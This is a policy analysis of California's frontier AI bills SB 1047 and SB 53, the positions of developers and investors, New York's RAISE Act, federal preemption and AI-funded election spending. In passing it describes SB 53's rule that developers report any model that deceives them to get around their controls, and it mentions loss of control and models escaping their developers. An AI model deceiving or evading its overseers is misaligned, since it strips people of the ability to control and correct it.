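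The comments on the veto letter are a rough substitute, though they come only from opponents. Ten of the 76 substantive comments expressed doubt that the feared risks were real. Ron Williams of Kindo, who wrote that there was no known path to a dangerous AI, was the only founder or chief executive to deny the danger outright. The other doubters included a lobbyist, a lawyer and a software engineer at Walmart. Founders wrote mostly about innovation, open models and California's economy, and did not give their view of the danger. They may have thought it too remote to mention, or expected other arguments to work better on Newsom.

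### The forecasts of 2024 in hindsight

Anthropic's range of one to three years ran from August 2025 to August 2027. In 2025, Newsom's working group on frontier models reported growing evidence that models contribute to the risk of novices obtaining chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and of humans losing control of AI. Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted the group's finding that developers' own reports showed "concerning capability jumps across threat categories". This supports Anthropic's expectation that the potential for misuse would grow quickly, and counts against LeCun's view that supporters were badly overestimating near-term progress.

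The finding concerned what models could do, not whether anyone had used them in an attack. It also relied partly on the developers' own tests, and developers might exaggerate a dangerous capability to make a model seem impressive or play it down to avoid regulation.

Brian Holtz, the Walmart engineer, made the clearest forecast from the other side, writing that "AI panic will look silly by 2028". That date had not arrived by late 2026 either. A serious attack would prove that SB 1047 was a good bill only if investigators also showed that a covered model had given the attackers help they could not easily have found elsewhere, and that the developer had skipped a precaution the bill required. Years without an attack would not prove the opponents right, because developers' voluntary safeguards might have prevented one.

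Wiener said that the working group included two opponents of SB 1047 and one person more sympathetic to it. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent critic of the bill, was among the leaders of the group, which found growing evidence of the dangers the bill addressed. She had not necessarily changed her mind, because her main objection had been that the bill would harm academic research and open-source development, and a person can believe that while taking the risks seriously.

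Amodei changed his position more visibly, but the change was in his view of regulation. Goldman reported that in June 2024 he wanted the industry to agree on a responsible scaling policy before California passed rules like those in SB 1047. When he warmed to the bill in August, he credited the amendments and cited no new evidence of danger.

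## SB 53: what was dropped and who changed position

SB 53 kept SB 1047's requirement that the largest developers publish a safety plan and follow it. It dropped the audits, the shutdown requirement, the ban on dangerous releases and the large penalties. Opposition was much quieter than in 2024. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 qualified approval, endorsed SB 53. Meta welcomed the law after Newsom signed it, and the two investment firms that had led the campaign against SB 1047 did not run a comparable one against SB 53. Business interests predicted this change better than political leanings or beliefs about risk did, though several other things changed at the same time.

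### How the working group arrived at "trust but verify"

After the veto, Newsom asked three people to advise him on frontier models: Fei-Fei Li, the Berkeley dean Jennifer Tour Chayes, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. People from both sides of the SB 1047 dispute contributed to their report. Joseph Gonzalez, who had warned Newsom that the bill would end open-source AI development, was a senior adviser. Ion Stoica, another opponent, reviewed the March 2025 draft, and so did two of the bill's supporters, Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig.

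The group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June. It endorsed no bill. Newsom had asked for rules based on evidence, and some opponents had called the feared harms theoretical. The report responded that evidence includes simulations, predictions and history as well as harm that has already happened. It pointed out that people don't have to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause extensive damage.

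The California Report on Frontier AI Policy drew its main lesson from tobacco companies, which concealed what they knew about cancer, and oil companies, which documented climate risks internally without fully sharing them. Both knew more about their products than anyone else and had a financial reason to keep quiet. The report did not accuse AI developers of the same conduct. It concluded that governments should draw on developers' knowledge but let outsiders check it, an approach it called "trust but verify".

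The group wanted developers to publish their safety practices and test results to build trust. An index of 14 major developers had scored them 31 percent on average for openness about how they reduced risks. The group also wanted independent evaluation to verify developers' claims. It wanted legal protection for outside researchers because many companies' terms of service forbid safety testing. It suggested protecting employees who report a breach of company safety policy even when no law has been broken. It also favoured a reporting system for harmful incidents, compulsory for developers and voluntary for users, that would start with a short list of harms.

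SB 1047 had contained much of this. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* said the recommendations mostly mirrored the policies Newsom had vetoed, except that they didn't seriously discuss liability. This slightly overstates the similarity, because the group's eight principles also omit SB 1047's shutdown duty and its ban on releasing dangerous models. Those were among the provisions that had most worried people who depended on open models, so Li could lead the group without contradicting her criticism of the bill.

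### From whistleblower bill to transparency law

SB 53 began in early 2025 as a much smaller bill. According to an early analysis reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), it protected whistleblowers at companies that had spent at least $100 million on computing for one model, and revived CalCompute, the public computing cluster. Nobody had registered opposition. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 on 28 May, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). That vote is poor evidence of support for the eventual law, because the bill did not yet require developers to publish anything.

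Wiener added the transparency rules on 8 July, three weeks after the working group's report, and his office announced them the next day in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. A week later, an Assembly committee tightened and narrowed the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for the 16 July hearing, proposed annual outside audits starting in 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow. It also limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue, to spare smaller startups.

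Legislators dropped the audits shortly before the final round of amendments on 5 September. By the end of that round, they had also raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower rules, and removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covered. The committee explained in a second analysis of *SB 53* (2025), for a hearing on 11 September, that these changes were meant "to address opposition concerns".

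The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September by 45 to 7, a count taken before the full roll call was available. The Senate agreed to the final text the next day by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Senators were about as divided over this milder bill as they had been over SB 1047, on which their last vote was 30 to 9. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) confirms the signing date.

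### What each bill required

Many summaries of SB 53 mix details from different drafts. The July draft defined a catastrophe as harm to more than 100 people, and the final text lowered the threshold to 50. Under the final text, developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but some accounts name the attorney general, as the July draft did. The table uses the final texts of both bills.

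| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training a model with more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing, or fine-tuning one above lower limits | Those training a model with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm addressed | Mass casualties, $500 million of damage from certain causes, or comparable harm | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
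| Safety plan | Published in redacted form, with a duty of reasonable care | Published framework that the developer must follow; no required level of care |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk was unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developer had to be able to shut down copies it controlled | No duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
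| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees whose work concerns the risk of serious safety incidents |
| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of the cost of training compute, or 30 percent for repeat violations, after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only; no harm needed |
| Large cloud customers | Identity checks | None |
| Changing the thresholds | A state agency could change the compute thresholds | Only the legislature, advised each year by the Department of Technology |

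SB 53's revenue threshold protects startups better than SB 1047's cost test did, but it doesn't exempt all of them. If a startup with $50 million in revenue trained a model using 2 × 10^26 operations, the computing would cost about $200 million at mid-2024 prices, and SB 1047 would have given the startup the same duties as Google. Under SB 53, the startup must publish a short report with details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, report serious incidents, protect certain whistleblowers and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. If computing prices fell to a quarter of that level, training the same model would cost $50 million. SB 1047 would then not have covered the startup, but SB 53 would still apply because it has no cost test.

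SB 53 also settles the dispute over fine-tuning. A company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model. A startup that adapts someone else's model with less computing power than that has no duties under the bill.

The statute's central requirement is that large developers write, publish and "comply with" a framework (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.12*, 2025). The framework must explain how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, what precautions it takes, how it uses outside evaluators and how it secures its model weights. The law doesn't say how good any of these must be. If a developer promises outside testing before each release and then skips it, the attorney general can seek a penalty even if nobody is hurt, but a developer that never made that promise can skip the testing without breaking any rule.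 A developer can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the change and the reason within 30 days.

SB 53 leaves open Amodei's worry from 2024 that a company could publish a very weak protocol at little risk to itself. Senator Scott Wiener's office confirmed in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* that the bill creates no new liability for harm caused by AI. People can still sue under ordinary tort law, and Transformer pointed out that courts could use the published policies to judge what reasonable care means in the industry.

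SB 53 goes further than SB 1047 on models that developers use internally. Large developers must regularly send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from this use. Developers must also report any model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk.

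### Did the legislature weaken the law too far?

Transformer argued that without audits the bill relied more on trust than on verification. The attorney general can punish a developer for breaking its own framework, but someone has to discover the violation first. With no auditor, that will often be an employee, and the late amendments limited whistleblower protection to fewer people. An engineer outside the safety team who learns that a manager hid a test result may have to rely on older laws, which mostly protect reports of illegal conduct. Outside testers hired as contractors also lost the protection they had in the July draft.

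The San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reported that every provision had become weaker to some degree, and that Wiener could not recall key details of the late changes when asked in November.

The rule on stolen models is one of the clearest examples. The July draft required developers to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights. Under the final law, a theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A developer that discovered a foreign government had copied its best model could therefore owe the state no report until someone was hurt. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended starting with a short list of reportable events to avoid overwhelming officials, but thefts of frontier models are rare and easy to define.

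The penalties are also small. The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company that could face it, one with $500 million in annual revenue. The business groups that opposed SB 53 called $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct violations. Their complaint has some merit for a late form, but the law ties the fine to the severity of the violation.

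Anthropic gave the best argument for passing the law anyway when it warned in its letter of support that competition could give developers growing reasons to cut back on safety work and disclosure. SB 53 makes it harder to cut back quietly, and it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The legislature acknowledged in its findings, quoted in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

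The critics are right that the state has few ways to check what developers tell it. The working group had written that transparency often needs separate verification to produce accountability, so the final law fell short on this point of the report it was based on.

### Who changed position

| Actor | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed |
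| OpenAI | Opposed | No registered position; asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead |
| Meta | Registered concerns and criticised the bill publicly | No registered position; called the law a positive step after the signing |
| Google | Opposed unless amended | No registered position; belonged to groups that opposed |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed publicly | No registered position; reportedly opposed |
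| Y Combinator | Opposed publicly | Unclear |
| Trade associations | Opposed | Nine business groups opposed, four of them unless amended |
| Dean Ball | Opposed | Thought it worth doing |
| Steve Newman, serial founder | None known | Supported |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller, Elicit | Elicit supported | Supported |
| Darius Emrani, Scorecard | None known | Supported |

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the final amendments. Amodei told KQED that the company had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because its "precise tests" would have been too rigid and quickly out of date. That is a harsh description of the final bill, which let developers choose their own tests. SB 53 met five of the requests that legislators had rejected in 2024, including 15 days for incident reports and a closed list of harms, though Amodei thought it could go further.

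On 11 August, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, sent Newsom a letter that did not name SB 53. He asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had joined the European Union's AI code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The policy researcher Miles Brundage suspected that OpenAI wanted fewer bills rather than consistent rules, because it had never set out principles for federal regulation. The final law contains a much narrower version of Lehane's proposal, which lets the Office of Emergency Services accept federal rules in place of some of California's only if they are at least as strict.

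A Meta spokesperson called the law "a positive step" towards balanced regulation, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. KQED took this to mean that other developers had "got behind" the bill. But Meta made the comment after Newsom had signed the bill, when opposition could no longer stop it. Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom’s Tech Ties With AI Bill* noted that Meta and Google belonged to trade groups that had opposed the bill.

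Dean Ball is a clearer example of a change in position. He had opposed SB 1047 and then worked as an AI adviser in the White House. In September 2025 he told Transformer that SB 53 would not settle most Americans' worries about AI, but that this "doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing". Soon after the 2024 veto, he had suggested considering transparency as a separate measure, so the bill had moved towards his position.

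The quotes from the three founders in the table all come from a press release by Wiener's office, which chose supporters. Newman, whose startup Writely became Google Docs, called the bill reasonable and well informed. Emrani, a former self-driving car engineer, argued that transparency had made that industry safer. Neither Newman nor Emrani is known to have taken a side in 2024, and Stuhlmüller's company had supported SB 1047, so there is no evidence that any of the three changed position.

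### Did the two investment firms oppose SB 53?

Neither the Senate's list of SB 53's supporters and opponents, verified on 9 September, nor the Assembly's list for the hearing two days later includes Andreessen Horowitz or Y Combinator. This doesn't prove that they stayed out of it, because Y Combinator was also missing from the Assembly's list in June 2024, the month it organised the founders' letter against SB 1047.

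Andreessen Horowitz probably opposed SB 53. A Project Liberty newsletter that drew on Politico's reporting listed the firm as an opponent. *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* also describes a blog post in which the firm vaguely suggested that some California bills might violate the Constitution's dormant Commerce Clause. The firm had made the same argument against SB 1047. But its post covered several bills and was a much smaller effort than its campaign against SB 1047, which included a 14-page letter and a website.

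Less is documented about Y Combinator. *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53* reported that venture capital firms were among the opponents but did not name Y Combinator. Transformer wrote that opponents of SB 1047 now complained mostly in Wiener's office instead of in public articles. Those opponents could include Andreessen Horowitz or Y Combinator, but Transformer did not say which companies had visited him. Y Combinator may instead have stayed silent.

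Fatigue is one possible reason for their restraint. In December 2024 Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz said he was tired of venture capitalists leading the debate on regulation, according to Brice's *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation* (2024). But by August 2025 both firms were backing a lobbying campaign against a similar bill in New York, according to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025).

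### Which explanation predicted the change?

If business interests determined who supported and opposed the bills, founders and their investors should have objected less to a narrower bill that exempted most startups. Large developers should also have objected less, since many already published safety policies. Any remaining opposition should have come mainly from groups representing companies above the revenue threshold.

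More than 50 organisations registered support for SB 53, and nine registered opposition, all of them business or trade associations. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 had outnumbered supporters by more than three to one. No startup or venture capital firm registered opposition to SB 53.

The associations' arguments also suggest that they were not lobbying for startups, which would be unlikely to complain that a law was too lenient on small companies. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association objected that SB 53 focused on "large developers" and left out small companies with dangerous models. They cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek and quoted the working group's warning against thresholds based on a company's size. Their point was reasonable, and the Chamber had made a similar one about SB 1047.

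Business interests explain Andreessen Horowitz's position less well. The firm had some reason to object to SB 53, since it had a stake in OpenAI and could expect other companies it owned to grow, but SB 53 would cost it far less than SB 1047 would have. A general dislike of state regulation explains its continued criticism at least as well.

If predispositions had decided the sides, most opponents of SB 1047 should have opposed SB 53 too, but Ball did not. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the sponsors, thought some critics were "just never going to be happy", which resembles Dan Hendrycks' 2024 prediction about venture capitalists. Andreessen Horowitz may fit that description. Most founders' silence isn't evidence either way, because a founder who dislikes regulation may still not bother to fight a law aimed at companies with $500 million in revenue. Predispositions may therefore influence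 which side founders would take, while business interests determine whether they take part.

Beliefs about risk help explain who supported both bills, but not why the opposition shrank. AI safety groups such as Redwood Research supported both. But people who fear a catastrophe should prefer the stronger bill, and Anthropic gave its firmer support to the weaker one. In its letter, it credited the switch from technical mandates to disclosure. New evidence of danger should also win over some doubters, and Bommasani and colleagues did report that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. Yet neither Ball nor Meta cited growing danger as a reason for their milder views.

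### Drafting, authority, Washington and late concessions

Better drafting removed some of the opponents' most effective arguments. SB 53 dropped the certification under penalty of perjury that they had portrayed as a threat of jail, the vague duty covering copies of a model modified by others, and the shutdown rule they had called a kill switch. According to Transformer, opponents complained instead about paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. But SB 53 also dropped the duty of reasonable care, which removed a real burden on developers, so it is hard to separate the effect of better drafting on opponents' positions from that of business interests.

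The working group's authority probably mattered most to Newsom, who had commissioned its report and would have found it awkward to veto a bill based on it. The report also made it harder to dismiss the bill as the work of people obsessed with doomsday, since a prominent opponent of SB 1047 had helped lead the group. The trade associations still quoted the report against the bill.

Attention had also moved to Washington. In July the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and companies that wanted national rules had reason to focus there. But this can't fully explain the weaker opposition to SB 53, because the two investment firms were fighting New York's bill at the time. SB 53's lighter burden doesn't fully explain why they fought harder in New York either. New York's bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and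 $30 million for later ones, but SB 53 also had a $10 million maximum until the late amendments. A simpler reason is that New York's legislature had already passed its bill, and only the governor could still stop it.

Technology companies helped win the late amendments that lightened disclosure rules for developers below the revenue threshold, according to Gizmodo, which cited Politico. But the amendments came too late to explain why the public campaign against the bill was so quiet. For much of the summer the bill still had audits, larger fines and a lower revenue threshold, yet the main registered opponents in July were the same trade groups as in September. The amendments better explain Anthropic's endorsement, which followed within days, and they may have made it easier for Newsom to sign the bill.

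## Was the objection to one bill or to state regulation of AI?

Among SB 1047's opponents, Andreessen Horowitz had an objection broader than one bill, while Y Combinator and OpenAI judged state laws more selectively. After the veto, Andreessen Horowitz fought New York's frontier AI bill, and its founders gave $50 million to a group that wants federal law to override state AI rules. Y Combinator also fought the New York bill, but its chief executive later backed another of Wiener's state bills and helped fund a group supporting Wiener's run for Congress. OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter.

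### The argument against fifty sets of rules

Andreessen Horowitz and its allies say they oppose a patchwork of state laws because it would hurt startups most. The argument is strong for many kinds of AI law. Suppose a startup sells software that screens job applicants in all 50 states, and each state's law costs it $20,000 a year in legal advice and paperwork. If the startup spends $5 million a year, the $1 million total is a fifth of its budget. For a company that spends $5 billion, the same amount is 0.02%. The startup would be better off under one federal law, even a stricter one that cost $100,000 to follow.

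A developer can't publish a frontier model's weights in 49 states and withhold them from the fiftieth, so a single state that banned the release could block it for the whole country, even though people elsewhere had no vote on the ban. This is a good reason to want Congress to write any rule on releasing models, whatever one thinks of the danger.

The argument about compliance costs is much weaker for these laws, because they exempt nearly all startups. Even if all fifty states passed such a law, an exempt startup's costs would be little higher than under one. It might pay a lawyer to confirm that it is exempt, and it might worry that a state would later lower the threshold. Most of the cost would fall on the developers that supply its models, and they can afford it more easily.

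People who prefer national rules can also disagree about how strict those rules should be. Wiener wants to make his California AI safety rules national, according to Mission Local (2026). Opponents who objected only to having different rules in each state should have been willing to accept strong federal rules in their place.

### The fight over New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have required developers of the most advanced models to write safety plans to stop their systems from enabling threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the state Assembly, co-wrote the bill. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator backed what Bloomberg Law called a "lobbying blitz" to persuade Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it.

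Someone who had opposed only SB 1047 could still have had reasons to oppose this bill. Like SB 1047 but unlike SB 53, it barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its maximum fines were also far higher than those in the final version of SB 53. But it did not require developers to be able to shut down their models, a requirement that had been one of the main complaints about SB 1047 in 2024.

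The two firms' campaign in New York sought a veto, which counts against the view that they merely wanted a better bill. Anthropic, by contrast, had sent legislators a list of changes in 2024 and reconsidered its position once they had made some of them. Other lobbying in New York was aimed at the bill's text. Sludge's *AI super PACs are unleashing millions to tilt primaries in their favor* (2026) reported that Bores opposed an industry effort to weaken the bill.

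Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. The maximum fine fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The second state to pass a frontier AI law largely copied the first, which weakens the patchwork argument. But some of the patchwork remains, since New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and California normally gives them 15 days.

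### What would replace the state laws?

In the same month, President Trump signed an executive order in which he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked officials to draft a federal law that would override many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 remained in force. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), California's laws are among the task force's targets.

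Federal preemption could replace state rules with national ones, or it could forbid state rules and put nothing in their place. The ban that the Senate rejected in July 2025 would have done the second, giving companies uniformity only by leaving frontier models without a comparable law.

In December 2025, Andreessen Horowitz published an outline for a federal law that would punish harmful uses of AI and set a national transparency standard for models. The law would still let states police harmful uses within their borders. The firm had therefore come to accept at least one duty on model developers, provided that Congress imposed it. This supports its claim that it wanted national rules, though a duty to disclose information is much lighter than the duty of care in SB 1047.

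Anthropic also wanted federal law to preempt some state AI laws, even though it favoured regulation. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the draft would have overridden some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but left laws on child safety and civil rights alone. Disclosure and incident reporting are the core of SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier.

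In exchange, the draft would have created a national system of evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department, check developers' models and be required to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. A developer could pay its own evaluator, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. SB 53 has no outside checks of this kind.

The government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could have suspended a model, and it would have had to persuade a federal court first.

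Advocates of AI safety regulation compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer thought Anthropic's draft made a dangerous model much harder to block and set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53, said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

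Anthropic replied that its wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The limits on blocking a model are harder to explain as careless drafting, because in 2024 the company had also wanted to restrict enforcement before harm occurred. Bullock's criticism is convincing, because the competitive pressure Anthropic warned about when it endorsed SB 53 would also lead developers to choose lenient evaluators.

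### Leading the Future and the groups that opposed it

The dispute moved into elections in August 2025 with the launch of Leading the Future, a super PAC that began with around $100 million in funding. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

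Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to the AI super PAC. Half of that total appeared in filings released in April 2026, when Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) linked Silicon Valley's record spending to its complaint about a growing patchwork of state rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, had each given $12.5 million by then. Ron Conway, the investor who reportedly lobbied against SB 1047, also donated. Neither Stan nor Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, names Y Combinator as a donor.

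A rival network, Public First, launched a few months later to support stronger safeguards. Gage reported that Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company barred the use of its donations for election activity, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave the network $1 million. The restriction matters less than it seems, because the group can spend Anthropic's money on public education and keep more of its other donors' money for campaigns.

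Fortune (2026) traced AI companies' involvement in elections to the fight over SB 1047. Leading the Future took its method from the cryptocurrency industry. According to Fortune (2025), its founders hoped to repeat the success of Fairshake, a super PAC that had Andreessen Horowitz among its largest donors and helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. Sledge described this model as building a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who favour unwelcome rules, and giving money to allies in both parties.

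Bores became the main target when he ran for Congress in New York City. The table lists his race and other races relevant to the dispute.

| Race | Spending by the two networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th district, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: more than $8.1 million against Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $3.2 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
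| Montana's 1st district | Leading the Future: about $590,000 for Aaron Flint | Flint lost |
| North Carolina's 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary | Buckhout won the primary but lost the general election |
| Colorado's 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost to Manny Rutinel |
| California's 11th district | Public First: reportedly $3 million for Wiener in October, on top of earlier support | Wiener won |

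The figures come from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (Stan, Gage, White, 2026) and *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* (Zhou, 2026). They are approximate because trackers and newspapers count spending differently. For example, White put the South Carolina sum at nearly $4.1 million, and Sledge put the two networks' combined spending on Bores at $21.3 million, less than the table implies.

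The patchwork argument alone doesn't easily explain the campaign against Bores, because a member of Congress can't add to the number of state laws. Bores could, however, have voted against preemption or written strict national rules, so a group that spent $8.1 million to keep him out of Congress was probably also worried about the content of federal law. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, described the spending as an effort to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push them.

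Punishment would also explain why Leading the Future spent so much on a race in which it had little to gain, since Micah Lasher, who beat Bores, had also campaigned on AI safety. The money could still have been useful if it frightened other legislators, but it cannot have frightened them much by November, when Wiener and Rutinel, who had also written state AI bills, won seats in Congress.

By Gage's count, Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. Its victories came mostly in safe seats, where its candidates would have won anyway. It finished with just over $20 million unspent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

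Public First did better, but its record depended heavily on party. The Democrats it backed in the general election won and most of its Republicans lost, in a year when Democrats took control of Congress and flipped more than 40 House seats. Groups that wanted stricter rules outspent Leading the Future's side, $44.4 million to $27.9 million, according to the Transformer tracker that Gage cited.

The results are weak evidence of what voters think of preemption. Many voters were angry about data centres, and rejected them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the same day. Graham's opponent in South Carolina called her "Data Center Darline". The donations are better evidence, because they show what Andreessen and Horowitz were willing to pay for. After the election, Leading the Future said it was committed to "a multi-cycle effort" and looked ahead to 2028.

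### Technology donors and Wiener's run for Congress

Wiener wrote SB 1047, the bill that started the fight, but Leading the Future did not target him as it had targeted Bores. His race is not among the competitive general-election contests that Gage lists for the group. One reason may be that Wiener's main rivals, Saikat Chakrabarti and Connie Chan, also called for regulation of technology companies, which left the group no better candidate to support. But so did Lasher in New York, so the backlash there may have mattered more. Sledge found that AI super PACs cut their spending sharply after the primaries.

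Some technology donors helped Wiener. Garry Tan of Y Combinator gave $25,000 to Abundant Future, a super PAC that supported Wiener, according to The Intercept's *This California Congressional Hopeful Opposes a Billionaire Tax* (2026). Chris Larsen, co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, gave $100,000.

Before making his donation, Tan had led the startup campaign against SB 1047, and The Intercept reported that one of Wiener's AI bills had angered him. But the two men agreed about much else. Tan had long supported Wiener's efforts to loosen the rules on building homes, and both opposed a proposed tax on California's billionaires, which Chan and Chakrabarti supported. Chakrabarti also wanted to turn struggling AI companies into public utilities, and Abundant Future ran advertisements against him. Tan had plenty of reasons to prefer Wiener even if he had not changed his mind about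 AI regulation, so his donation shows only that Wiener's AI bills did not outweigh those reasons.

Larsen's support is easier to connect with AI, because he has said he backs candidates who promote AI regulation. He also planned to spend millions on Bores. *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener*, an October 2025 appeal, recommended Wiener to donors worried about AI risk but ranked Bores slightly higher, because its author was more confident that Bores would keep AI safety a priority.

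Chakrabarti accused his rival Wiener of meeting AI lobbyists and then weakening an AI bill until it was "practically meaningless", and said the industry's support was Wiener's reward, New India Abroad reported. Legislators did weaken SB 53 late in the process, and Anthropic got several changes it wanted. But the largest AI-related spender behind Wiener was a network that campaigned for tighter rules, so its support is hard to explain as a reward for loosening them.

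Public First Action's $3 million in October nearly matched the $3.43 million that Wiener's own campaign had raised for the primary, by CalMatters' count. He won Nancy Pelosi's seat in November, beating Chan, whom Pelosi had endorsed, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026).

### A state bill that Y Combinator's chief executive liked

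Tan and Wiener also worked together on a state bill in 2026, which failed. SB 1074, the BASED Act, would have stopped the largest digital platforms from favouring their own products over those of smaller companies. A search engine, for example, could not have pushed its own shopping service above a rival's. The bill applied only to platforms worth more than $1 trillion with at least 100 million monthly users in the United States.

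Senator Scott Wiener's office published a list of endorsements the day after announcing the bill. Tan, listed as chief executive of Y Combinator, argued that "if you build something great, you should win or lose on the merits". Kim-Mai Cutler, a partner at the venture capital firm Initialized Capital, praised the bill for "tightly scoping obligations to only the very largest platforms". Yelp co-founder Jeremy Stoppelman and Marvin von Hagen, founder of the AI startup Poke, also supported it, as did Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored SB 1047.

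The Intercept described Tan as Wiener's partner on the bill and noted that Y Combinator would probably have benefited from it. Neither account names Y Combinator as a formal sponsor, so Tan's endorsement is the clearest evidence of its involvement. Andreessen Horowitz is not on the list.

Tan's support for SB 1074 is hard to reconcile with a general objection to state regulation of technology. If every state wrote its own version, platforms would face the same patchwork of laws that AI developers complained about. SB 1074 would have put duties on Apple and Google and given startups better access to customers. SB 1047 would also have put its duties on large companies, but startups stood to gain little from it directly and feared losing the models they built on. Y Combinator's positions on both bills fit the interests of the companies it owns shares in better than a principle about which level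 of government should regulate.

### Critics who accepted voluntary audits

Other opponents of SB 1047 supported a milder AI safety law. Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator, proposed a bill to create a voluntary testing system. Fathom, a nonprofit that co-sponsored the bill, published a letter supporting it, signed by a group of AI academics and researchers. Decoded's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes* reported that the bill was winning over people who had opposed the previous year's broader proposal.

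Newsom signed McNerney's SB 813 in September 2026. The law sets up independent verification organisations, which are private auditors that the state approves. No developer has to hire one. If someone sues a developer over harm caused by AI, the developer's audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability, as Moses quoted the law. A court could treat a good audit as a sign that the developer had been careful, but could still find the developer negligent.

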